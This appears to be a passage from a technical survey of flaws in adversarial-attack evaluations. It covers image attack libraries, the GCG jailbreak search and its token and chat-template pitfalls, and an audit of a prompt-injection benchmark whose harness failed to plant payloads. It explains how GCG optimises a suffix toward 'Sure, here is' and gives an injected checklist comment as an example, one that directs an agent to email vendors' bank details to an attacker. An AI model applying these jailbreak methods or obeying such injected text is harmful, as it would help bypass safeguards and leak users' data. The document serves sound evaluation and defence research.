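AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, has a related fault. If it finds no adversarial image, it returns the original. This does no harm when the tester is evaluating the network AutoAttack was run against, since the attack has failed either way. But in a replay test, where the returned images are fed to a second network, the harness counts the clean image as an attack. The unfinished perturbation that AutoAttack discarded might have fooled the second network.

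### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, noted which indicators of attack failure each one triggered, and applied the corresponding fixes. They used 100 images per defence, so one percentage point is one image.

| Defence | Main problems in the original attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
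| k-Winners-Take-All | Jagged loss, wrong image returned | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random loss, wrong image returned | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (one of its detectors) | Tiny gradients that shrank the steps | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Search ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Too few steps, search stuck where the model rejects the image | 75% | 3% |

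The checks raised no alarms on two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. Pintor and colleagues chose the seven defences because earlier work had already exposed most of them. The experiment therefore shows that the checks can detect known failures, but it does not show how often they would catch an unfamiliar one.

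They also ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two different losses. One was cross-entropy. The other, DLR, compares the logits and divides by their spread, so that multiplying all the logits by 100 makes no difference. Robust accuracy under the two losses often differed enormously:

| Defence | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
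| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 3% | 68% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 2% | 20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 35% | 28% |

Neither loss was better in every case. On k-Winners-Take-All, both gave results far from the 9% that the repaired attack achieved, because neither averaged out the jagged loss surface.

Pintor and colleagues tested six defences from leading conferences, and all six triggered the sixth alarm. They call these evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for five of the six. In those five, the unlimited attack failed on only two to five of ten images, and a search that fails at a huge perturbation may still work well at 8/255.

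The other defence, by Stutz and colleagues, is a more serious case. APGD left its accuracy at 90% with either loss, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. A later benchmark, AttackBench, lists the same defence with a clean accuracy of 89.92%, so APGD had achieved practically nothing. In AttackBench's tests, attacks reduced the accuracy to zero with changes of about 0.005 or less per pixel, a sixth of the limit that Pintor and colleagues had allowed. The two teams may have set up the defence differently, but the alarm was probably right that the attack had failed.

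### AttackBench

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attack designers' own code. The targets were five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per image, with each forward pass and each gradient computation counting as one query.

AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts queries and saves the best adversarial image that passes through. It scores an attack on that saved image even if the attack returns a different one, so a library's users may get worse results than its AttackBench score suggests.

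Many attacks need a fixed limit ε. AttackBench runs these attacks repeatedly, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrows the range to find the smallest ε that works.

AttackBench ranks attacks by "optimality", which the conference version of *AttackBench* (2025) defines as

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's accuracy on clean images, and $A$ is the area under the curve of its accuracy as ε grows. $A^{*}$ is the same area for an imaginary best attack, which uses, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. $\varepsilon_0$ is the value of ε at which this best attack reduces accuracy to zero.

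If a network classifies all four clean images correctly, $\rho$ is 1. Suppose the smallest perturbations that any attack has found for these images have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 4. One attack needs sizes 2, 2 and 4 for the first three images and fails on the last, and the failure counts as size 4. Each area is the average of the four sizes, which is 2.5 for the smallest known perturbations and 3 for this attack. The attack's optimality is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 67%. An attack that fails on every image scores zero. A score of 100% means that an attack matches the best known results, though an unknown attack could still do better.

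### The same attack in different libraries

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, warns that the same attack can perform very differently depending on the library. Its main example is APGD on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the sum of all the pixel changes. The attack's optimality was 90.9% in one implementation and 26% in ART.

The main cause they found was ART's default of starting each search from five random points, where the other implementation uses one. The extra searches used up the query budget before AttackBench could try smaller limits. This default is hardly a bug, because extra starting points usually make an attack stronger when queries are unlimited. The 90.9% is also for a variant designed for this type of limit. The general version of APGD in another library, AdvLib, averaged about 81%.

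An attack designer's own code can also perform worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original APGD code had an optimality of 39.1%, compared with 97% for AdvLib's version. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR loss.

Some larger failures appear only in the detailed results of *AttackBench*. The next table shows success rates with no limit on perturbation size, so a working attack should approach 100%. AttackBench counts images the network already misclassifies as successes, so an attack that does nothing has a success rate equal to the network's error rate on clean images.

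| Attack and measure of size | Network | Clean error | A working version | A failing version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, largest change to any pixel | Ordinary | 5.2% | Original code: 100% | Torchattacks: 5.2% |
| FAB, sum of changes | Ordinary | 5.2% | Original code: 94% | Torchattacks: 5% |
| PGD, Euclidean length | Adversarially trained | 7.6% | Foolbox: 100% | DeepRobust: 9.5% |
| PGD, sum of changes | Adversarially trained | 7.6% | Foolbox: 100% | ART: 24% |

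The attack in the first row, Torchattacks' APGD, was a no-op. When AttackBench gave it CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, it ran the network forwards once, computed no gradients and stopped. The same attack made about 800 forward runs and scored among the best when it received one image at a time. Cinà and colleagues do not discuss this case, and it is unclear whether the fault is in Torchattacks or in the way AttackBench called it.

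In the second row, the working and failing versions of FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes, both averaged 311 forward runs and 1,544 gradient computations, so the failure can't be detected from the query count.

The published optimality scores also hide these failures, so the success rate is a better guide here. Torchattacks' APGD is listed at 66% on the ordinary network, although the formula should give zero to an attack that never fools a correctly classified image.

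The programming errors that Cinà and colleagues describe are mostly crashes. For example, Foolbox's version of the FMN attack stops with an error when the attack is limited in how many pixels it can change. Crashes can't make a defence look robust, because they produce no result.

### When a defence paper takes all its attacks from one library

A defence paper may list its accuracy under FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD, all from the same library. These attacks may share a loss, batch-handling code and a rule for choosing which image to return. One fault can then weaken all four, so they may not be independent tests. On the distilled network, for instance, every attack that used cross-entropy would have computed zero gradients.

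Averaging results across attacks can also let a broken attack make a defence look stronger than it is. If three attacks each reduce accuracy to 50% and a broken fourth leaves it at 95%, the average is 61%, but a real attacker would not use the fourth. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for averaging in this way. A better measure is the share of images that withstand every attack. Here it would be at most 50%, and a broken attack can't raise it.

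Using a second library helps, particularly if its attack has a different loss, and would have exposed every failure in the table above. But two libraries can give matching results because they share a fault, as the four with the same PGD error did. A tester can guard against that error in any library by wrapping the attack in code that saves the best image. The tester can also run each attack once with no size limit and compare its success rate with the clean error rate, using the same batch size and measure of perturbation as in the main test.

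An accuracy measured with a single library can still be reliable. On AttackBench's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, PGD from five libraries succeeded on every image and had an optimality of 94.6 to 97.9%. The worst failures involved less common measures of perturbation size, batches of images, or defences that made the gradients unreliable.

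## Jailbreak attacks on language models: token and chat-template errors

Attack code for language models can have faults similar to those in the image libraries. A search program may optimize for a response opening that the model never uses, or build an input that no user could type. Most of these faults weaken an attack without disabling it, and they are hard to notice because the printed text often looks correct.

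### How GCG searches for a suffix

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are numbered pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

In a chatbot, the user's message is only part of the model's input. A chat template combines it with a system message, which contains the developer's instructions, and with control tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. The last control tokens mark the start of the model's reply.

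Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. The suffix is meant to make the model begin its reply with a target phrase, such as "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that has begun in this way often goes on to comply. The search minimises the loss

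$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the whole input, including the template and the suffix, and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the target phrase. The loss falls as the target becomes more likely.

There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so an attacker can't take small steps as PGD does. GCG swaps whole tokens instead. With the default settings of Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used version of the attack, the search runs as follows:

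1. Start with a suffix of about 20 filler tokens.
2. Compute the gradient at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of how each possible replacement would change the loss. Keep the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes, each with one random replacement from these lists.
4. Discard candidates whose tokens change when the program converts them to text and back.
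5. Run the model on the rest and keep the candidate with the lowest loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 250 rounds.

Zou and colleagues reported that GCG elicited harmful behaviour from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 99 of 100 requests. An inaccurate gradient harms GCG less than PGD, because GCG runs the model on each candidate before choosing one. But GCG depends entirely on having the right target tokens.

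### A missing whitespace token

Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, begins each reply with a whitespace token. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to the target phrase, even with the correct template, so the tester has to insert it.

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out the whitespace token by running GCG against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 91% of the prompts with the token and 63% without it. The gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The faulty test would make the model appear to withstand 37% of the attacks instead of 9%.

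The missing token hampers the search. Suppose, for example, that the model begins 99.9% of its replies with whitespace, and that the chance of "Sure" coming next depends on the suffix. Suppose too that "Sure" is equally likely to begin the rare replies without whitespace.

| | Weak suffix | Strong suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first word is "Sure" | 1% | 50% |
| Loss if the target includes the whitespace token | 4.6 | 0.7 |
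| Loss if the target omits it | 11.5 | 7.6 |

The faulty loss still falls when the suffix improves, so the attack still works on many prompts. But the loss can't fall below 6.9 unless the suffix stops the model from beginning its response with whitespace. The search therefore uses some of its steps on swaps that make whitespace less likely but don't help make the model comply. Beyer and colleagues write that shifting probability away from whitespace tokens is much harder than shifting it between ordinary words.

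The scoring rule probably raised both rates. Beyer and colleagues judged a reply at every step and counted a prompt as broken if any reply was harmful, so even a poor search had 250 chances to succeed. The gap between the rates could be different with a single attempt per prompt.

The fault could also distort comparisons between models, because it affects only those that begin their replies with whitespace. Gray Swan AI's nanoGCG has a setting that adds a space before the target, but it is off by default, so the tester has to know which models need it.

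### Why the printed text looks right

Many tokenizers drop a space at the start when they convert tokens to text. The faulty target and the model's real reply then look identical in print:

| | Printed text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty target | Sure, here is | Sure · , · here · is |
| Start of the model's reply | Sure, here is | whitespace · Sure · , · here · is |

Programmers run into this outside security research too. In a forum post about a programming tool, *Eponec*, a user printed a token stored as "▁terminate", where "▁" stands for a space, and got "terminate". In another thread, *The tokenizer has two ids for the same token*, a user found that tokens 700 and 1867 printed as the same two characters. The tokenizer chooses between them by their position in the sentence.

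The problem also affects models other than Llama 2. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence against suffix attacks, and the defence has to recognise particular suffixes. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, it compares token IDs because comparing text can't reliably distinguish a token with a leading space from one without.

Beyer and colleagues recommend that testers do the same with the target. Testers can let the model answer a harmless request, print the token IDs of its reply and check that the target phrase begins in the same way.

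### Template, filter and number format on Llama 3.1

Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with six slightly different set-ups. They describe all six as honest attempts a researcher might make. The reference set-up used Meta's recommended template with a system message, a strict filter for impossible inputs and 16-bit model weights. Each of the other rows changes one part of this set-up, and the last column shows which changes are faults.

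| Change | ASR | Fault or legitimate choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | Reference |
| Default template from Hugging Face's software library | 85% | Fault if the test is of the model as Meta recommends using it |
| nanoGCG's filter | 78% | Fault, because it accepts some inputs that no user could send |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% | Choice, because users can type them |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | Choice if the product also uses them, otherwise a fault |
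| No system message | 47% | Fault if the developer's instructions call for one |

The 85% is slightly ambiguous because the paper's text reports the older filter for this run too, while its table lists the strict one.

Most of these differences may be noise. With 100 prompts per set-up, the difference between two rates near 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points, or perhaps somewhat less here because all the runs used the same prompts. Only the 30-point drop without a system message is clearly larger than chance would produce. Beyer and colleagues don't explain why the attack worked better with the message, but a tester who forgot to include it would have made the model look much safer.

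Leaving out the whole chat template can raise or lower an attack's success rate. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, sent 210 harmful questions to two models, with and without the models' templates. They also tried an attack that leaves each question unfinished to get the model to complete it.

| Model | Input | ASR with template | ASR without template |
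|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain question | 16.7% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unfinished question | 18.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Plain question | 42.4% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Unfinished question | 65.5% | 32.6% |

On plain questions, Llama looks safer than Qwen with the chat templates but less safe without them. A harness that accidentally dropped the templates would therefore rank the models in the wrong order. It would also make the attack on Llama look powerful, although the attack hardly beats the plain question when the templates are applied, as they are in a chatbot.

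The position of the adversarial tokens also affects an attack's success rate, but choosing one position over another isn't a bug. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised the tokens either before or after the request. Putting them first raised GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45 to 60%, but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 94 to 71%. A test that uses only the usual position, after the request, may therefore be weak for some models even though its code works correctly.

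### Token sequences that no text can produce

GCG works with token IDs, whereas the user of an online chatbot sends text, which the service's tokenizer splits into tokens. Different token sequences can spell the same text, but the tokenizer normally produces only one of them, so users can't submit the others.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) explains this with a toy vocabulary that contains single letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokens re · v · ol · ution spell "revolution", but the tokenizer turns that word into a single token. If GCG finds a suffix containing those four tokens in a row, sending the suffix as text won't reproduce them.

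nanoGCG's filter catches this case by converting the suffix to text and back. However, it checks the suffix on its own and so misses merges with the neighbouring text. Suppose a request ends in "tell me more", and the suffix follows without a space and begins with v · ol · ution:

1. **During the search**, the model reads m · o · re from the request and v · ol · ution from the suffix.
2. **The filter** converts the suffix to "volution" and back. It gets v · ol · ution again and accepts the suffix.
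3. **Sent as text**, the two parts become "morevolution", which the tokenizer splits into m · o · revolution.

The three suffix tokens and the last token of the request have disappeared. Tokens can also merge at the other end of the suffix, where it meets the template. The effect on the score depends on how the harness tests the finished suffix.

| Harness sends | Model receives | Error in the score |
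|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | m · o · re · v · ol · ution | May count a success that no chatbot user could reproduce |
| Text | m · o · revolution | May count a failure for an attack that did not arrive |

Suppose that 60 of 100 searches find a suffix that works as token numbers, but 9 of the 60 are unreachable. The ASR is 60% when the suffixes are tested as token numbers. If none of the nine works as text, the ASR is 51% when they are tested as text, because the nine undelivered attacks count as failures. The right figure probably lies between the two, because a search that rejected unreachable candidates from the start might have found working replacements for some of the nine.

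When a suffix's tokens change, it can keep nearly all of its effect, some of it or none. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models and sent them as text to commercial chatbots with other tokenizers. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. But they had optimised these suffixes on many requests and several models at once, which may have made them more robust than a suffix tuned to one request.

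Control tokens cause a similar problem. If the search can use them, it can find a suffix that ends the user's turn early and makes the remaining tokens look like the start of the model's reply. Beyer and colleagues found that nanoGCG and HarmBench's attack code often fail to exclude control tokens and other impossible inputs. One cause is that the filter misses control tokens that a developer added to the tokenizer after building it.

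An unreachable input can still be a valid attack, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can feed it any token numbers. That person can also write the start of the model's reply or retrain the model, so they hardly need a suffix. The filter matters most for testing what users of a hosted chatbot could do.

### The AdversariaLLM audit

*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025) describes a toolbox for testing language models. The team applied its stricter filter to 750,000 candidate inputs from the records of 3,000 GCG runs. nanoGCG's filter rejected 54.7% of the candidates, and the new filter rejected 56.4%. The new filter removed extra candidates in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that existing filters had accepted were unreachable.

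The problem is smaller than the 94% figure suggests. On average, the extra rejections were about 4% of the candidates that nanoGCG's filter accepted. Each run contributed 250 candidates, so a typical run would have about four extra rejections, and nearly every run would have at least one. An extra rejection affects the score only if the harness counts a success from that candidate. On Llama 3.1, changing the filter moved the success rate by one percentage point.

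Without a filter, unreachable sequences would be far more common. GCG strings together unrelated fragments, and more than half of its candidates change when a program converts them from tokens to text and back. Ordinary text rarely changes this way. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on marking machine-written text, cites a test of Llama 2 in which the conversion changed fewer than 0.3% of tokens, though 33.6% of the 200-token texts contained at least one change.

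The AdversariaLLM team proposes several repairs:

- **Tokenise the whole conversation at once** and check that the full sequence survives conversion to text and back. The program can then divide it into request, suffix and template, allowing for any merges.
- **Correct the template and control tokens** for each model. The team found templates that differed from the developer's, and wrong or missing tokens for ending a turn.
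- **Correct the length limits.** With a wrong setting, the software may cut a long input short.
- **Store the token numbers** that the model receives at every step, including those from the template. Some templates insert the current date, so the same program may send a different input the next day.

They also found a fault in how common software handles several prompts at once. If the prompts differ in length, the model's replies can change far more than rounding errors would explain. When Llama-3.1-8B processed prompts together, its 256-token replies matched those it gave to each prompt alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% using the team's own code.

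The effect was extreme for R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. With the common software, its batched replies matched its single-prompt replies for an average of 0.45 tokens, so they usually differed from the first token. With the new code, they matched for about 110 tokens. A harness that tested R2D2 in batches with the common software would therefore have judged replies that the model doesn't give when it handles one prompt at a time. These figures don't show whether that made the defence look better or worse. The new code did slightly worse than the common software on one of the six models, Phi-3-mini.

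*AdversariaLLM* reports that its token corrections raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, and gives GCG on Llama-2-7B as the example. Beyer and colleagues' whitespace experiment found a gap of the same size with the same attack and model, so this is probably the same effect rather than independent confirmation.

### Target phrases that a model avoids

A correctly tokenized target can still be a poor choice. Beyer and colleagues asked a range of models for a harmless blog post about a software library and computed the loss for a reply beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". No model had a reason to refuse, yet the loss varied widely. It was extremely high for versions of models that had gone through three kinds of safety training, probably because the training data contained similar openings as examples of what to avoid.

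GCG usually aims for this kind of opening, so it is at a disadvantage on these models. A low success rate may mean that the model has learned to avoid a phrase rather than to refuse harmful requests. R2D2 may be an example. It resisted GCG and did relatively well against AutoDAN, which also aims for a fixed opening. But it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and the fixed opening matters much less.

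A tester can reduce this problem by choosing a target that resembles how the model usually agrees to a request. If GCG then succeeds much more often, the original search partly failed.

### Evidence from newer models

The experiments on whitespace and filters used models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated them on newer models. The closest results are Kim and colleagues' for Qwen3-4B, which cover only the chat template. Other recent studies run GCG without varying how it handles tokens, and many still use old models, such as Llama-2-7B in a 2026 study by Eddoubi and colleagues.

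*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests and three ways of judging the replies. On Qwen3-8B, GCG succeeded on 74% of the requests when the judge only looked for standard refusal phrases, and on 28% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Without any attack, these rates were 8% and 0%. GCG therefore still has an effect on a newer model, although it is unclear from these results whether a token fault weakened it.

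Their results for Vicuna show how easily a broken attack could go unnoticed. By the stricter judge, GCG succeeded on 34% of the requests, but 24% succeeded without a suffix. If a bug had removed every suffix, the reported rate might have dropped by only ten percentage points, or five requests.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 4.0% of harmful requests, compared with 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to attack because their loss is more complex.

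There are at least two other possible explanations. Tan and colleagues' search tried 100 candidates in each of 200 steps, less than a sixth of the total under nanoGCG's default settings, and a larger model may need a longer search. The target may also have been in the wrong place, though they don't say where they put it. If the model normally begins with its reasoning, a target that puts "Sure" first has the same fault as one that omits Llama 2's whitespace token, but on a larger scale. Running the attack again with the target after the reasoning, and with more candidates, would help to separate these explanations.

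## A prompt-injection benchmark that did not deliver 39 of its 43 payloads

An attack can fail to reach the model at more points in an agent test than in a chatbot test, because the harness must first plant the attacker's text in an email, file or database. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection whose harness planted only 4 of its 43 payloads. The benchmark still reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Shaw rebuilt the test and planted all 43 payloads, the model followed none of them.

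The missing payloads did not make Llama look safe, because a scoring fault counted much of its normal work as successful attacks.

### How the payloads went missing

Each attack scenario had a free-text field for the data source in which the payload belonged. The harness compared this field with four fixed strings and inserted the payload only if one of them matched. With made-up strings, the code worked roughly like this:

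```
if source == "inbox":          add payload to an email
elif source == "shared file":  add payload to a file
elif source == "database":     add payload to a table
elif source == "attachment":   add payload to an attachment
# any other value: carry on without the payload
```

A scenario with "vendor file" in this field would pass all four comparisons and run without its payload, and the harness would give no error or warning. Nothing had restricted the program that generated the scenarios to the four strings, and 39 of the 43 scenarios lost their payloads. (Shaw gives the number as 38 in one later passage.)

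All 39 trials still ran and counted as attacks, and they did contain some hostile text. Every scenario used the same small set of emails and files and the same table, and according to Shaw, the suite amounted to one fixed payload repeated dozens of times. The benchmark's paper had described a varied set of multi-step attacks.

### How the scoring hid the fault

The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever the agent did with it. Many of the users' own tasks needed the same tools.

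In one of Shaw's examples, a user asks an agent to open a checklist and confirm that each vendor on it is in the database. The attacker has hidden a comment in the checklist, telling the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. Suppose the old harness had run this scenario and failed to insert the comment:

1. The agent reads a clean checklist.
2. It queries the database for the vendors' names, as the user asked.
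3. The attacker's list includes the query tool, so the harness records a successful attack.

A scorer that also checks the arguments, meaning the details the agent passes to the tool, would not make this mistake.

| What the agent does | Scored by tool name | Scored by arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the vendors' names for the user | Success | Failure |
| Emails the bank accounts to the attacker | Success | Success |
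| Uses no tools | Failure | Failure |

If the harness had checked arguments against each scenario's own attack goal, almost all of the 39 undelivered attacks would have failed, and the ASR would have been at most about 9.3% (4 in 43). Such a low figure for a small model might have led someone to look for the missing payloads, but 62.8% was believable.

The dilution formula, measured ASR = *dp* + (1 − *d*)*b*, shows how much the undelivered attacks contributed. The share delivered, *d*, was 4/43, and the measured ASR of 62.8% is 27 successes in 43 trials. At most four of those successes came from delivered attacks, so at least 23 came from the 39 trials without the intended payload. The recorded success rate in those 39 trials, *b*, was therefore between 23/39 and 27/39, or 59 to 69%.

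Missing payloads raise the ASR whenever *b* is larger than *p*, the success rate of delivered attacks, and lower it whenever *b* is smaller. Suppose that half of the attacks would succeed if delivered. The same delivery fault could then produce either of these results:

| Scorer | Successes in 4 delivered attacks | Successes in 39 undelivered attacks | Measured ASR | ASR with full delivery and correct scoring |
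|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks arguments | 2 | 0 | 4.7% | 50% |
| Checks tool names | 2 | 25 | 62.8% | 50% |

Some of the successes in the undelivered trials may have been real injections in which Llama obeyed the default payload instead of the intended one. The old harness did not log individual runs, so nobody can work out how many.

### Errors that counted against the defence

The benchmark also measured each defence's false-rejection rate, meant to be the share of harmless tasks that the defence blocks. Many of these tasks required files that the shared environment did not contain. When the agent got a "file not found" error and could not finish, the harness counted the failure as a false rejection by the defence. One sign of the bug was that even agents with no defence had a high false-rejection rate.

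This fault also led to a wrong conclusion about a model. The earlier report attributed Gemma 4 12B's 100% false-rejection rate to an inability to use tools, but when Shaw gave Gemma ten trivial tasks, it made valid tool calls on all of them. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not use tools and failed all ten. Shaw describes its security as unmeasurable, since an agent that can't use tools can't leak anything.

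Shaw's replacement does not fully solve the problem. It still counts every uncompleted harmless task as a false rejection, and Shaw attributes all of these failures to the defence. But even with no defence, Llama has a rate of 8.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, has 7.7%. Subtracting the undefended rate is better. A defence in which a second model reviews each tool call raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 7.7% to 11.5%, so the agent failed about two more tasks out of 52.

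All of these faults were hard to find because the old harness saved only overall percentages. Shaw found them by reading the source code alongside the scenarios. Without saved counts, the benchmark's team had also worked backward from rounded percentages to get counts for their significance tests, and they had never calculated the main p-value.

### Scoring the same runs twice

Shaw's new harness saves every tool call with its arguments, so Shaw could apply both scoring rules to the same 258 attack runs. Scoring by tool name gave 56 successes (an ASR of 21.7%), while checking the arguments gave 3 (1.2%). The tool-name rule had counted 53 of the 255 failed attacks as successes.

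This is the cleanest measurement in the audit because only the scoring rule differs. The total, 258, is consistent with six passes through the 43 attacks, four with GPT-5.6 Terra and two with Llama. All three real successes were against GPT-5.6 Terra.

Re-scoring saved runs can't correct for missing payloads, because a saved run only shows how the agent responded to the text it read. If the checklist didn't contain the hidden comment, the tester has to insert it and run the agent again to get a response to it. Shaw therefore reports this fault as a count, with 4 payloads delivered before the repair and 43 after it, and gives no general figure for its effect on the ASR.

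The fall from 62.8% to 0% for Llama is harder to interpret than the re-scoring result, because the two harnesses also used different payloads and environments. Llama was clearly active in the new test, since it opened the email, file or table containing the payload in 41 of the 43 attacks and used the tools the user's task required in 72%. But the new payloads are subtle and need several steps, so Llama might still obey a cruder one, perhaps even the old default payload. Shaw concludes only that the reported vulnerability "does not survive a valid harness", not that the model is safe.

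*GRAD* (2026), a paper on defending agents, points out that a payload can reach the model's context without being an effective attack. In its own tests, a direct attack failed in all 68 confirmation runs. Shaw's result for Llama would be stronger if another payload had succeeded against that model in the same harness.

### What zero successes would prove

If the old harness had scored correctly and recorded no successes in 43 trials, a reader would have concluded that 43 attacks had failed, even though it had delivered only four payloads.

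If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attacks delivered, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Four failed attacks don't rule out a model that follows about half of all injections, because at a 50% success rate four attacks in a row would fail one time in sixteen. The row for 41 counts only the attacks that Llama read. These bounds are one-sided, while Shaw's two-sided interval has an upper end of 8.2% for 43 attacks.

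The bound may be too optimistic even if every payload is delivered. The 43 scenarios come from one suite and use the same five tools, so their results may not be independent. The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the suite, and an attacker who studies the model could succeed more often.

### Checking that a scenario can measure something

Shaw distinguishes schema validity from measurement validity. A scenario has schema validity if the program can read it, and all 39 scenarios that lost their payloads met that standard. A scenario has measurement validity only if the payload can reach the agent, the user's task is possible in the environment, and the attacker's action triggers the success condition while legitimate actions do not.

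To enforce this, the new harness changes how testers write a scenario:

- **The payload has an address**, such as `file:procurement/onboarding.md`. If that file doesn't exist, the run stops with an error.
- **Each scenario has its own emails, files and database tables.** The user's task can succeed, and changes made in one scenario can't affect the next. A real database engine runs the queries, so a destructive one has visible effects.
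- **The success condition covers a tool and its arguments.** In the vendor example, the agent must send an email to an address containing "vendor-check". If a condition lists several arguments, they must all match in a single call.

Before any run, the program also performs four feasibility checks. It rejects the whole suite if it finds one of these problems:

1. An address does not lead to an existing file, email or table column.
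2. A success condition depends on a tool or column that does not exist, so the attack could never count as successful.
3. The payload is somewhere that the user's task gives the agent no reason to read.
4. The environment can't support the tools that the user's task requires.

During the run, the harness saves the scenario's environment, each tool call and its result, anything a defence blocked, the agent's final answer and the outcome of each success condition. It also records the model, the software versions and a digital fingerprint of the suite, so other testers can tell exactly what ran.

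Shaw writes that this design makes the four defects "unrepresentable", which is too strong. The checks can confirm that a task calls for a certain file, but the agent may still not open it, which happened with Llama in two of the 43 attacks. A success condition can also be too loose. The vendor example's condition checks only the address, so an email asking whether the request is genuine would count as a successful attack. A simple extra test is to run each scenario without its payload and see whether the success condition is met anyway.

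Checking arguments also requires a detail that appears in the attacker's tool call but not in the user's, and many existing scenarios lack one. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* describes an attempt to build an automatic scorer for MCPTox, a benchmark that places the attacker's instructions in a tool's description. Only 203 of its 1,348 cases had both an identifiable target tool and a marker distinguishing the attack from the user's request. When the attacker's goal depends on meaning, such as leaking a paraphrased secret in an email, Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge, but prefer fixed checks on tool calls where possible because these are more stable.

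### Does the same thing happen in other benchmarks?

Shaw does not name the audited benchmark, and its developers don't appear to have replied publicly, so readers can't check the count of missing payloads or the original 62.8%. Shaw has released the new harness but is withholding the full attack suites until the final version of the paper appears. Shaw calls the benchmark representative, but a single case isn't enough to show that. Shaw suggests that the most valuable next step is to count how often the four defects occur in published benchmarks.

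The new suite's attacks are fixed, so they do not adapt to the model or the defence. The suite is also too small to compare defences on a strong model. Shaw calculates that detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60 to 35% would take 62 attacks per defence. With no defence, GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed only one of the suite's 43 attacks, so a defence had almost no room to lower the rate.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a related fault in a benchmark it names, Agent Security Bench (ASB). ASB adds the attacker's tool to the set the agent has chosen and counts any call to that tool as a success. When the researchers let GPT-4o choose freely from the full list of tools, which still included the attacker's, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The original figure, which they call inflated, is still meaningful if a real attacker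 could force a tool into the agent's selection, but most readers would take it to measure how often injected text misleads the agent.

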